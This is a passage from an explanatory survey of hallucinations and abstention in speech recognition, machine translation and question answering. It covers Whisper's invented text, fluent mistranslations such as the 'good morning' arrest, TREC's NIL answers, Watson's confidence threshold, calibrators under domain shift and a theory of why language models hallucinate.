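Later work suggests the problem is general. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) ran seven recognisers on 57,390 segments of company earnings calls and had people check 3,611 on which the recognisers disagreed most. All seven invented text. CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper retrained to transcribe every sound a speaker makes, did so in 21.4% of the checked segments, Whisper large-v3 in 23.8%, and three Nvidia recognisers in 30% to 34%.

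These rates describe unusually hard audio, but they give a minimum for the whole collection. The 858 faulty Whisper large-v3 transcripts alone are 1.5% of all segments, close to the figure from the interviews in 2023. The most common inventions, such as "you", "okay" and "thank you", would not look odd in a business call. But a language model that graded the inventions rated more than a quarter of each recogniser's as severe, meaning that they changed or contradicted what the speaker said.

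How often newer recognisers built around large language models invent text depends on the audio. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports results for two of them, using an automatic test for invented text. Both rarely invented text on VoxPopuli, a set of parliamentary speeches, but the rate reached 20% on noisier telephone calls. In *NIM4-ASR* (2026), the developers' own tests found rates below 0.6% for several recent recognisers in each of five kinds of benchmark speech, although one recogniser reached 1.8% in one kind. Those rates are low enough to make a buyer confident, but they are weak evidence of how the recognisers would perform on a bad telephone line.

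Recognisers of this kind also fail in new ways. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists translating the speech without being asked, carrying out a spoken instruction instead of writing it down, repeating phrases, and leaving out large parts of the speech. It proposes choosing among the candidate transcripts by how well they fit the sound, which restores some of the influence the acoustic model had in the older design. This method reduced such errors in four recognisers and left their accuracy on standard tests largely unchanged.

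### Teaching a recogniser to stay silent

Hallucinations are easy to count in recordings without speech, because any transcribed word is an error. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips of noise, silence and everyday sounds. It produced text for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up 35% of the hallucinations, and others credited subtitles to an online community, which suggests that Whisper learned them from video captions.

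The same researchers added noise before or after speech that Whisper had transcribed correctly. When Whisper kept five candidate transcripts during its search instead of one, the share of recordings with invented or looping text rose from about 20% to 28%, and to 37% if noise also overlapped the speech. The wider search found more probable transcripts, but those were more often wrong.

The researchers then compared remedies on a new set of sounds. Some used a voice detector, a separate program that removes the parts of a recording without speech. Another deleted loops of repeated text and any phrase on a list of phrases that recognisers often invent. The table gives the results without overlapping noise.

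| Remedy | Recordings with detected inventions | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% |
| Skip silences longer than 20 seconds | 14.6% | 39.8% |
| WebRTC voice detector | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Silero voice detector | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Delete loops and listed phrases | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Silero, then delete loops and listed phrases | 0.0% | 6.5% |

The zeros are weak evidence, because the researchers detected inventions by looking for the same loops and listed phrases that this remedy deletes. The word error rate is a better guide, and by that measure a good voice detector accounts for most of the improvement. The detector checks for speech before the recogniser starts, which the recogniser does poorly itself. The researchers left "thank you" off the list because it is so common in real speech, so the most common invention stays in the transcript. The list also deletes "thanks for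 watching" when a presenter really says it.

Other remedies change Whisper's internal activity. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, found that a small set of features in that activity helps to show when Whisper is inventing text. By adjusting the activity, they cut the share of non-speech clips that produced text from 86.9% to 27.3% for Whisper large-v3, with little harm to its transcription of speech. The starting rate is more than twice the 40.3% measured for the same model in 2025, so the rate depends heavily on the choice of clips, and results from different tests are hard to compare.

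Retraining on recordings without speech also works, but Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found that it can teach the model to suppress text without teaching it to tell when text is wrong. The version that wrote the least on non-speech also recovered the fewest phrases that people had really spoken, and deleted 58% of repeated speech. It had replaced inventions with omissions, which readers can't see either. Zolkepli therefore collected 40,891 phrases that Whisper tends to invent, in 100 languages, and made synthetic recordings of them to train the model to transcribe those phrases when they are spoken. His best version wrote text on 2.4% of silent clips, down from 61.9%, and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, up from 69.8%. On real recordings without voices, it still produced about half as many words as before.

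### Flagging doubtful transcripts

A program could mark invented text for a person to check instead of suppressing it. Barański and colleagues tested this on earnings calls held out of the training data. Their best detector, a simple classifier that uses the internal states of Whisper large-v3, caught 58.5% of the transcripts with invented text, and 53.9% of its alarms were correct. Two general language models did worse, even though they could compare each transcript with the correct one. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) reports that telling a language model about Whisper's typical inventions made its alarms much more precise, but simple classifiers were still better. A measure of how odd the wording was did poorly because the inventions are usually short and fluent.

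These scores come from difficult audio, where about 15% of Whisper's transcripts contained invented text. The published figures imply that the best detector also raised a false alarm on nearly 9% of the transcripts without any. If the detector performed the same way on ordinary recordings, where 1.4% of transcripts contain invented text, about 9% of its alarms would be correct, or one in every eleven or twelve. It would probably raise fewer false alarms on clearer speech, but the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1% for half of its alarms to be correct.

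## Machine translation: which errors a reader can see

People who read a translation usually can't read the original, so they have only the translation to judge by. They can judge its fluency (how natural it sounds) but not its adequacy (how well it keeps the meaning of the source). They can therefore see an error only if it leaves broken sentences, untranslated words or a statement that makes no sense in context.

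### Rule-based translators that always answered

METEO refused sentences that its grammar could not analyse, but many hand-written translation systems did not. Boitet (1989), in *Current projects at GETA on or about machine translation*, calls METEO a "partial" system and contrasts it with a "total" one, which attempts every sentence, even one that breaks its rules. GETA, Boitet's group in Grenoble, wrote its rules by hand. Its first systems, before 1970, were partial, but by 1989 all its systems were total. Older designs analysed a sentence in successive levels, from word forms to logical relations. If the deepest level failed on one part, the program had to refuse the whole sentence or translate all of it from a shallower analysis. GETA kept every level in a single structure so that its programs could avoid that choice.

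Boitet places Systran, a commercial rule-based translator, in an earlier generation. Wheeler (1984) recalls that the European Commission bought it in 1976 with a dictionary of about 6,000 entries. Early translation programs mostly followed what Hutchins (1981) calls the "direct" approach, analysing the source only as far as they needed to choose words and put them in order. Such a program does not look for a complete parse, so a missing parse cannot stop it. Pigott (1993), who worked on Systran for years, remembers a French sentence from February 1976 that began "sur l'autre main", a word-for-word copy of "on the other hand". The program did not refuse to translate, but French readers would have seen from the literal wording that something was wrong.

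Arnold and Johnson (1984), in *Robust Processing in Machine Translation*, explain why a translator that always answers is harder to check. If T is the correct mapping from inputs to outputs and P is the program meant to carry it out, P can fail on an input x by

- returning nothing
- returning something ill-formed
- returning something well-formed that is not T(x).

A program can detect a blank or ill-formed result by checking its form. The usual repairs loosen the rules or patch the output, so more errors come out well-formed and pass this check. Arnold and Johnson call such errors "more dangerous and insidious" and say that in many cases it would be better to produce no output. They wanted developers to keep the strict program separate from its fallback, so that a later check could compare the result with what the strict rules allow.

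### One question, seven translators

Phrase-based statistical systems, which dominated the field before neural ones, store short stretches of text with their translations and use a model of word sequences to choose how to join them. A neural translator generates its output piece by piece, as Whisper does, choosing each piece based on the source and the output so far.

*A Linguistic Evaluation of Rule-Based, Phrase-Based, and Neural MT Engines* (Burchardt, Macketanz and colleagues, 2017) compares seven translation systems on the same German test sentences. One sentence was "Warum hörte Herr Muschler mit dem Streichen auf?", which means "Why did Mr. Muschler stop painting?" The verb "aufhören" ("stop") is split here, with "auf" at the end of the sentence. Without "auf", "hören" means "hear" or "listen".

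| Translator | Type | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Lucy | Rule-based | Why did Mr Muschler stop with the strike? |
| Google Translate, February 2016 | Phrase-based | Why heard Mr Muschler on with the strike? |
| Open-source system | Phrase-based | Why was Mr Muschler by scrapping on? |
| Google Translate, November 2016 | Neural | Why did Mr. Muschler stop the strike? |
| University of Edinburgh | Neural | Why did Mr. Muschler stop with the stump? |
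| DFKI (German research centre) | Neural | Why did Mr Muschler listen to the rich? |
| RWTH Aachen University | Neural | Why did Mr. Muschler listen to the stroke? |

All seven outputs are wrong. The phrase-based ones are broken enough to make a reader suspicious, while the others are more or less normal English questions. The newer Google version is probably the most misleading, because nothing about it is odd. The evaluation still counted the outputs with "stop" as correct, since this item tested only the verb.

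Lucy and the older Google system correctly translated "Ich hätte nicht lesen gedurft" ("I would not have been allowed to read"). The open-source system kept a German word in its output, "I would not have read gedurft". All four neural systems produced good English that left out the idea of permission, such as "I should not have read".

Lucy handled 75% of the 777 German items correctly, the neural Google system 73% and the phrase-based one 46%. But 529 of the items tested verb forms, which Lucy's developers had written into its rules. On the other 248, Lucy got about four in ten right and the neural Google system nearly six in ten. Burchardt and colleagues did not choose the items to be representative, so the totals can't be used to rank the systems.

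### Outside the training domain

The German in those tests was fairly ordinary. To test unfamiliar text, Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a neural and a phrase-based German–English system on each of five kinds of text: laws, medical documents, software texts, the Koran and film subtitles. They also trained one system of each type on all five kinds together, then tested every system on each kind. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the words and short phrases of a translation match a human one. The table gives simple averages of their scores.

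| Training and test text | Neural | Phrase-based |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on the same kind | 30.9 | 31.7 |
| Trained on one kind, tested on another | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| Trained on all five kinds | 31.0 | 31.7 |

The neural systems lost 87% of their score on unfamiliar text and the phrase-based systems lost 78%. The phrase-based system did better in 17 of the 20 mismatched pairings. Training on all five kinds of text restored the full average, so these systems depended on the dataset much more than parsers did. However, Koehn and Knowles chose domains much further apart than those researchers usually compare, and few people would use a translator trained on the Koran for software manuals.

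The paper prints each system's output for the subtitle "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you"), which shows how the failures looked to a reader in a way the scores do not.

| Training text | Neural output | Phrase-based output |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | Sughum gravecorn. | In order to implement dich Schaue. |
| Medical documents | EMEA / MB / 049 / 01-EN-Final Work progamme for 2002 | Schaue by dich around. |
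| Software texts | Switches to paused. | To Schaue by itself. |
| Koran | Take heed of your own souls. | And you see. |
| Subtitles | Look around you. | Look around you. |

Three of the four mismatched phrase-based systems left German words untranslated, so a reader can see that the program had trouble. The neural outputs are almost unrelated to the source. Koehn and Knowles worry most about sentences like "Take heed of your own souls", which would mislead somebody who only wanted the gist. However, the neural output "Sughum gravecorn" is visibly nonsense, and the phrase-based output "And you see" is a silent error.

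The difference comes partly from how the systems treat unknown words. A phrase-based system with no stored translation for a word usually copies it. A neural system that splits every word into smaller pieces it knows always has something to translate. The verb "einkesselte" ("closed in on") did not occur in the training data of two other systems that Koehn and Knowles compared. The phrase-based one produced "police einkesselte him", while the neural one split the verb into four pieces and produced "police stabbed him".

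Guessing still gave better results on average. The neural system translated 60.1% of unseen words correctly, against 53.2% for the phrase-based one. Copying did that well because many unseen words are names or numbers, which should often stay unchanged. But the neural system also left out more words, an estimated 5.9% of the source against 3.5%, and a reader can't see an omission if the rest of the sentence makes sense. Macketanz, Avramidis and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Translation*, give the example of a phone instruction, "Tap Settings> About> More info", from which a neural system dropped "Tap", leaving what still reads as a tidy list of menu items.

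Training on too little data had a similar effect to training on the wrong data. Koehn and Knowles trained English–Spanish systems on growing shares of a 386-million-word corpus. With 1/1024 of the data, the neural system scored 1.6 and the phrase-based one 16.4. With 1/16, the neural system was slightly ahead, and with all of it, the neural system led by 31.1 to 28.4. They compared how the neural system translated one headline, "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama", at each size. Trained on the smallest share, it produced Spanish meaning "a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination". With 1/64 of the data, about six million words, it attributed the strategy to Syria instead of the Republicans. The second translation is much closer to the source and would score far better, but a newspaper reader is less likely to doubt it.

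### How often fluent translations are wrong

In *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019) tried to count such errors. They built 36 systems that translated Arabic, Chinese, Farsi, German, Korean and Russian into English. For each language they trained three neural and three phrase-based systems, with one of each type trained on general text such as subtitles and news, one on transcripts of TED talks, and one on both. All the systems translated the same 1,982 segments from TED talks.

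The researchers counted a translation as "fluently inadequate" if an automatic fluency score was high and two automatic adequacy scores were low. One adequacy score was BLEU. For the other, a program sorts the words of the system's output S into groups of similar meaning, and does the same for a human translation R and for the two together. If I counts the groups,

similarity = (I(S) + I(R) − I(S ∪ R)) / I(S ∪ R)

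Suppose the output has four groups, the human translation has five, and they share three, so the two together have six. The similarity is 3/6, or 50%. Dividing the three shared groups by the four in I(S) gives 75%, the proportion of the output's content that the human translation supports. A low figure is a sign of invented content. Dividing them by the five in I(R) gives 60%, the proportion of the human translation's content that appears in the output. A low figure here is a sign of omission.

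The fluency score was much weaker. By human ratings, 57% of all translations were fluent, as were 61% of those the score labelled fluent, so the label added little information. Martindale and colleagues accept that their counts are probably too high and use them mainly to compare systems.

Even so, no system produced fluently inadequate translations for more than 2% of the 1,982 segments, or about 40. The neural systems consistently produced more of them than the phrase-based ones, although their BLEU scores were higher for every language and every training set. A buyer who compared average quality would have chosen the system that made more of the errors readers are least able to see. Unlike those of Koehn and Knowles, the neural systems kept their lead in BLEU even when trained only on general text, perhaps because talks resemble subtitles and news much more than laws resemble the Koran.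 Further training on TED talks reduced the errors.

In a talk about crows, one Chinese segment says that crow parents also teach their children these skills. The neural system trained on general text translated it as "i 'm afraid i 'm not going to have to go to bed". The phrase-based system trained on the same text wrote "parents also teach their children the skills like this ?", which is clumsy but keeps most of the meaning. The remark about bed may have come from subtitles, which made up 11 million of the 36 million training segments. A reader would probably notice that it didn't belong in the talk. Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021) argue in *Machine Translation Believability* that people who can't read the source respond to a translation based on how likely they think it is to have the right meaning. If so, a complete invention may be safer than a small change, such as "Republicans" becoming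 "Syrians", because readers are less likely to believe it.

### How readers react to each kind of error

In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) surveyed readers to test whether they lose trust in a system that misleads them. Participants in the United States read five news translations, supposedly all from one system, and rated their trust in it before and after seeing a human translation of each. All three groups of participants saw good translations except for the fourth, which was good for one group, clumsy for another, and fluent but wrong for the last. The researchers kept 89 responses after removing people who failed the comprehension questions.

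Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy translation and recovered fully after the next good one. After the misleading translation it fell by only 0.21, which did not differ significantly from the group that saw only good translations. Participants' trust in the misleading translation itself rose from 3.00 to 3.11 after they read the human version, but this change is also too small to be meaningful.

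Either these readers cared more about fluency than accuracy, or they didn't notice that the human version contradicted what they had read. Participants were asked about comprehension only before they saw the human version, so the survey can't show which explanation is right. Some of the loss of trust in the clumsy translation was also justified, since half of the participants who had understood the good translations misunderstood it. The study was a small pilot with one example of each error, and the participants had nothing at stake.

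If the result holds, developers have an even stronger reason to avoid visible failures than the ATIS scoring of 1993 gave them, because these readers lost more trust over a visible flaw than over a misleading translation. A developer who wants to keep customers would then gain more by making sentences fluent than by correcting their meaning. Martindale and Carpuat wanted developers to reduce misleading translations or flag them for the user.

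### The "good morning" arrest

In October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post. A police spokeswoman confirmed that officers had held him "on suspicion of incitement" and soon released him, according to The Times of Israel's *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* (2017). Most other details come from the newspaper Haaretz. Police would neither confirm nor deny its account, according to the AFP report *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (The Express Tribune, 2017).

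Haaretz reported that a Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, and that Facebook's translator turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before he was arrested. The linguistics blog post *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (Language Log, 2017) quotes this account and finds the description of the mistake puzzling. According to Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’*, Arabic speakers told Haaretz that the transliteration Facebook used was not an Arabic word but could look like the verb "to hurt".

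Less is known about the program. Facebook used its own proprietary software, and IBTimes UK's *Palestinian arrested by Israeli police after Facebook mistranslated his 'good morning' post* (2017) reports that the company had announced a move to neural translation that August, but this does not establish which system handled the post. A phrase-based system could have made the same mistake by matching the Arabic to a wrong entry, so the case is poor evidence against neural translation in particular.

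The case is better evidence about visibility. A two-word command has almost no grammar to get wrong, so even a weak translator could produce it fluently. If the program had left the Arabic untranslated, the officers would probably have had to ask someone who could read it.

### Detecting invented translations

Martindale and colleagues' method needs a human translation, but a detector in real use has only the source, the output and whatever numbers the translation system provides.

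Of these numbers, the probability that the translation system assigned to its own output takes the least computation. To offset the effect of length, a detector would normally use the geometric mean of the word probabilities (the nth root of their product for n words). The table compares a correct and an invented translation of "Schaue um dich herum", using made-up probabilities.

| Translation | Probability given the source | Average per word | Probability without the source | Ratio |
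|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look around you | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.00001 | 12,000 |
| Take heed of your own souls | 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.018 | 0.51 | 0.0068 | 2.7 |

The invented sentence has the higher average because, although its opening word is improbable, the later words follow easily from the earlier ones regardless of the source. The ratio in the last column compares this probability with the probability of the same words under a model not given the source, much as a speech recogniser compares a word with a filler model. The source makes "Look around you" far more likely but hardly affects the invented sentence, so the ratio separates the two clearly. But the ratio can catch only translations that ignore the source. A program that misread the Arabic for "good morning" as a form of "to hurt" would have been using the source, so "hurt them" could get a high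 ratio.

Another approach compares the source with the output directly. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a simple version that counts the most repeated phrase in the translation and flags the translation if that phrase occurs many more times than the most repeated phrase in the source. Of the hallucinated translations the researchers studied, 60% to 80% contained such repetition. A reader would notice most of these cases too, so a detector is most needed for the remaining 20% to 40%. These percentages apply only to translations already identified as hallucinated and do not measure how often a language model invents text in ordinary use.

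The researchers also looked for source sentences that tend to cause hallucinations. Of 2,178 English sentences that led to hallucinations in Chinese, only 5 to 19 did so in any one of the other target languages, so screening the source text for them would not work well. The small overlap suggests that a reader could check a translation by translating the sentence into a second language and comparing the results, though both translations can contain the same ordinary misreading.

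A stricter test is whether the source implies the output. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines a hallucination as an output that the source does not entail, and tests whether openly available language models can pick out which of two candidate translations is hallucinated. A working detector has a harder task, because it usually has a single translation and must decide whether to flag it. Hu and colleagues found a similar gap between the two tasks for grammar. An entailment test also misses many omissions. "He was arrested" follows from "He was arrested and released", so a translation that leaves out the release would pass.

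Quality estimation trains a model on translations that people have rated, so that it can predict a rating for a new translation without a human version to compare. The model could in principle learn to catch every kind of error. Sun, Guzmán and Specia, in *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality*, found that the usual test collections made these models look better than they were. Most translations in the collections were good, and some patterns in the data happened to correlate with high or low ratings. A model could score well when given only the source or only the translation.

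An estimator that relies on accidental patterns is a particular problem outside the training domain, where those patterns are unlikely to hold and invented translations are more common. It could give "Take heed of your own souls" a high rating for any source sentence.

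## Question answering with the option to decline

Most of the translators and speech recognisers described so far had to give an output, and their developers gained little by letting them refuse. The rules of some question-answering tests and one television quiz made it worthwhile for a program to judge whether its own answer was right.

NIST, the US standards institute that had scored the ATIS programs, also runs the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). In 1999 it added a track for programs that answer factual questions, such as "Who invented the paper clip?", from a collection of news articles. For the first three years a program could return up to five ranked answers to each question. It scored 1 if its first answer was right, 1/2 if the first right answer came second, and so on down to 1/5. A wrong answer lowered the score only by pushing a right answer further down the list, so a program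 had no reason to leave a place empty.

### Questions with no answer in the collection

In 2001 the organisers stopped guaranteeing that the articles contained an answer. According to NIST's *Proceedings* for that year, a program could reply "NIL" if it found that no answer was present. NIST's *main task* page lists 49 questions for which the judges accepted "NIL" as correct. In 2002 there were 46 such questions out of 500.

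"NIL" meant that the collection contained no answer, not that the program was unsure. The judges marked it wrong whenever the articles did contain an answer, so a program got no credit for replying "NIL" just because it was unsure. In 2002, replying "NIL" to every question would have been right 9.2% of the time, so "NIL" was another guess, worth making only when the program's best answer was even less likely to be right.

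The University of Waterloo's program in 2002 assumed that every question had an answer in the articles, and returned "NIL" only in rare cases. Its best run got 37% of the questions right, according to the abstracts in NIST's *Proceedings* (2002). The assumption could lower its score by at most 9.2 points. Voorhees reports in *Evaluating the Evaluation* that many other programs returned "NIL" when they failed to find an answer. The leading programs, except the top scorer, did badly at recognising which questions had no answer.

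### Ranking answers by confidence

Voorhees, who ran the evaluation, thought that in many applications a wrong answer is much worse than a "Don't know". For 2002 the organisers therefore allowed only one answer to each question and required every program to list its 500 answers from the most to the least confident. The new measure was the confidence-weighted score:

score = (1/Q) × Σ (number right among the first i answers) / i

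where Q is the number of questions and the sum runs over every position i from 1 to Q. The score is the average of the share right so far, taken at each position in the list. The table works it out for a test of four questions.

| Answers, most confident first | Share right so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right, wrong, wrong | 1, 1, 0.67, 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Wrong, wrong, right, right | 0, 0, 0.33, 0.50 | 0.21 |
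| Wrong, right, right, right | 0, 0.50, 0.67, 0.75 | 0.48 |

The first two programs give the same number of right answers, but the one that lists its right answers first scores almost four times as high. It also outscores the third program, which gets three out of four right but is most confident about its only mistake. In the real test, too, an entry that got 54.2% of the questions right outscored one that got 58.0% right, a difference of 19 questions.

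The score depends on both accuracy and ranking, so it should be compared with the scores that random and perfect orderings would give. A program that gets a share a of its answers right has an expected score of a if it lists them in random order, and a score of about a × (1 + ln(1/a)) if it lists every right answer before every wrong one. IBM's statistical question-answering system got 29% of its answers right and scored 0.455. Its expected score would have been 0.29 with a random order and about 0.65 with a perfect one, so its ranking was a little less than halfway from random to perfect.

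Most programs used question type in their rankings, because some types are easier to answer than others. Some compared the scores of their candidate answers across questions, and a few groups used questions from previous years to learn which features predicted a right answer. How often an answer appeared on the Web was also a strong predictor.

With 500 questions, the measure gave a right answer in first place about 3,400 times as much weight as one in last place, which made the judges' opinions important. Three judges assessed each answer independently, and they disagreed on half of the answers that at least one of them had marked as something other than wrong. Some accepted "Kidman" as the name of Tom Cruise's wife, while others insisted on "Nicole Kidman". Voorhees found that the ranking of the programs was still stable enough to use, though slightly less stable than a ranking by the number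 of right answers.

A ranking also doesn't show a user where the right answers end, even if it puts all of them ahead of the wrong ones. To show that, a program needs to give each answer a confidence score that can be interpreted without comparing it to the others.

### Watson and the buzzer

*Jeopardy!* is an American television quiz in which three players press a buzzer to respond to a clue. A right response adds the clue's value to the player's score, a wrong one subtracts it, and not responding leaves the score unchanged. This scoring distinguishes a wrong answer from no answer, which the TREC judges did not do. In February 2011 IBM's program Watson played two games against the former champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter.

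David Ferrucci, who led the Watson project, had been on another IBM team in the 2002 TREC evaluation. That team's program applied several answering methods to the same question and combined their results. Watson also produced many candidate answers and scored them in parallel. Rashid (2011), in *IBM's Watson Wins in 'Jeopardy,' Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography*, describes one component that gathered source material that might support a candidate and another that scored how well the material supported it. Watson's confidence in an answer depended on how the evidence for it compared with the evidence for the program's past answers. The whole process took about three seconds, according to IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion*.

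Watson scored each candidate separately, so the confidences of its top three answers could add up to more than 100%. They could also all be low when every candidate was poor, unlike a speech recogniser's word posteriors.

Watson tried to buzz only if its confidence in its best answer exceeded a threshold, normally 50%. Since a right answer gained as much as a wrong one lost, this threshold maximised its expected score. The double penalty in ATIS had implied the same threshold. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (2014) reports that later simulations favoured a lower threshold early in the game. One likely reason is that an opponent can take a clue that Watson leaves. But Watson was slightly overconfident around 50%, and many of its wrong answers in that range helped its opponents find the right one, so its developers thought that 50% may have been prudent. Near the end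 of a game, the best threshold could be quite different. In some positions, where a wrong answer could make Watson lose a game it was otherwise certain to win, the developers prohibited it from buzzing however confident it was.

### Why Watson answered "Toronto"

Each game ends with Final Jeopardy, in which the players bet part of their winnings and then must all write a response. In the first game, the category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue described a city whose largest airport is named after a World War II hero and whose second largest is named after a World War II battle. Both humans wrote "Chicago". Watson displayed "What is Toronto?????", with question marks that the developers had added to show its low confidence.

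Ferrucci explained afterwards that category names in *Jeopardy!* only weakly suggest the type of answer, so Watson gave them little weight. If the clue itself had contained "U.S. city", Watson would have given American cities more weight. Several places in the United States are called Toronto, and the Canadian Toronto has an American League baseball team. Chicago was second on Watson's list.

Rashid puts Watson's confidence in Toronto at about 30%, while members of the Watson team reportedly gave about 13% for Toronto and 11% for Chicago. Both figures for Toronto are far below the threshold, so on an ordinary clue Watson would not have answered and nobody would have seen the mistake.

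Watson lost only $947 and finished the game with $35,734. Players in Final Jeopardy bet after seeing the category but before seeing the clue, so the bet cannot have reflected Watson's confidence in "Toronto". Watson's lead is a better explanation, since Rutter, in second place, finished with $10,800. Ferrucci called it an intelligent bet by a program that "knew" it did not have the answer, but he also asked why a player so far ahead should take a risk.

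The question marks flagged Watson's wrong answer as uncertain. Twitter users still mocked it, but a person who needed to know the city would have had a reason to check. In the same match, Watson said "I'm going to guess" before a response in which it had 32% confidence, and that response was correct.

Watson learned to score its confidence by practicing on a large stock of old *Jeopardy!* clues, and the clues in the match were of the same kind. IBM wanted to use the technology in other fields, and *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) mentions health care, compliance and national security. The quiz results don't show whether answers scored at 80% confidence would still have been right about 80% of the time in those fields.

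### Confidence when the questions change

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tested how reliable a program's confidence is when the questions differ from those it was trained on. They used BERT, a neural network from Google, trained on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Given a question and a passage, the network picks a stretch of the passage as the answer. It gives every possible stretch a probability, and the simplest confidence score is the highest of these.

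The network got 81% of new SQuAD questions right. On five other collections, which included news articles and trivia questions, it got between 18% and 48% right. Its confidence was lower on those questions, but not by enough. Answers it gave with 60% confidence were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time on the other collections. This is a measured case of the problem in the invented table at the start, where a program kept reporting 90% confidence on text it mostly got wrong.

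A single threshold cannot handle both kinds of question. If developers set it to suit SQuAD, the program answers too many unfamiliar questions, and if they set it for the unfamiliar ones, it refuses many familiar questions it would have got right. When all the questions came from one kind of source, the simple score did about as well as anything else Kamath and colleagues tried. It failed when familiar and unfamiliar questions were mixed, as they are for most programs the public uses.

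Their remedy was a second program, called a calibrator, that predicts whether the first one's answer is right. It uses only seven inputs: the length of the passage, the length of the answer, and the first program's five highest answer probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one other collection, then tested the two programs together on an equal mix of SQuAD and a third collection that neither had been trained on. They repeated this for all 20 combinations of the second and third collections.

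The results give the share of test questions each method could answer while keeping a given accuracy. The table converts the averages into counts per 1,000 questions.

| Rule for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never decline | 599 | 401 | 0 |
| Network's own probability, 80% accuracy | 386 | 96 | 518 |
| Calibrator, 80% accuracy | 448 | 112 | 439 |
| Network's own probability, 90% accuracy | 190 | 21 | 789 |
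| Calibrator, 90% accuracy | 265 | 29 | 706 |

At 80% accuracy, the calibrator let the program answer 56.1% of the questions instead of 48.2%. Even so, cutting the wrong answers from 401 to 112 meant withholding 151 right ones, and cutting them to 29 meant withholding 334, more than half of the right answers the program could have given. With a perfect judge of the same network's answers, the program could have answered 74.9% of the questions at 80% accuracy.

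As in ATIS, whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the penalty. With a double penalty, the calibrator set to 80% accuracy scores best in the table, but above a penalty of about 3.2, the 90% setting scores better.

Kamath and colleagues read 100 of the calibrator's most overconfident errors in each of two combinations, and found that 62% in one and 34% in the other were valid alternatives or differed from the expected answer only in where they began or ended. The true accuracy was therefore somewhat higher than the table shows.

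The calibrator also depended on its own training data. It helped most when the extra collection resembled the test collection, for instance when both used snippets from the Web. No other collection helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Passage length was one of the most useful clues, and Kamath and colleagues point out that it differs greatly between collections. The calibrator may therefore have learned partly to recognise a question's source by passage length, which would not help with a source whose passages are as long as SQuAD's. Sun and colleagues found similar accidental patterns in models that estimate translation quality.

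Kamath and colleagues also tested the difference between "NIL" and "I don't know". A later version of SQuAD contains questions that the passage does not answer, but training the network on these did not make it noticeably better at declining when it was likely to be wrong. Nor did the confidence scores reliably identify the unanswerable questions. Using them for this gave a result of 53 to 54 on a test where always giving the most common response would score 49. The unanswerable questions looked just like the others, and a network trained without them got them all wrong.

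They observe that older programs had a "natural ability to abstain". SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program from the early 1970s, recognised statements that it could not parse or found ambiguous. QUALM, from 1977, answered questions about stories by building a chain of reasoning, and gave no answer if no chain supported one. The calibrator is an attempt to add such a check to a network that has none, but it checks how the network behaved rather than whether a reason for the answer exists.

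### Why a language model produces false statements

Unlike Kamath's network, which could only copy an answer from a passage, a language model can compose one with or without a source. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three popular models, without Web search, for the title of his doctoral dissertation. None gave the right title or year, and none declined to answer.

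Those anecdotes about obscure facts come from models that have since been replaced, and they can't establish a rate of error or refusal. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, use them to introduce a two-part theoretical explanation.

The first concerns pretraining, the stage in which developers fit a model to a huge collection of text. The resulting base model gives every string a probability, which we can use to sort statements into valid ones and errors. Let |E| be the number of plausible errors and |V| the number of valid statements, and call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. We then test this sorter on a mixture that is half real text, which we assume to be free of errors, and half errors picked at random. It can accept an error or reject a valid statement.

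- It accepts an error. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so if the sorter accepts 10% of all errors, the model must produce errors at least 10% of the time.
- It rejects real text. If the model resembles its training text, its own output falls below the threshold about as often as real text does. Valid statements can make up only a little of that output, because there are few of them and each has a low probability. The rest must be errors.

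Adding the two gives

error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the sorter − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between how often real text and the model's own output lie above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would fit the text better.

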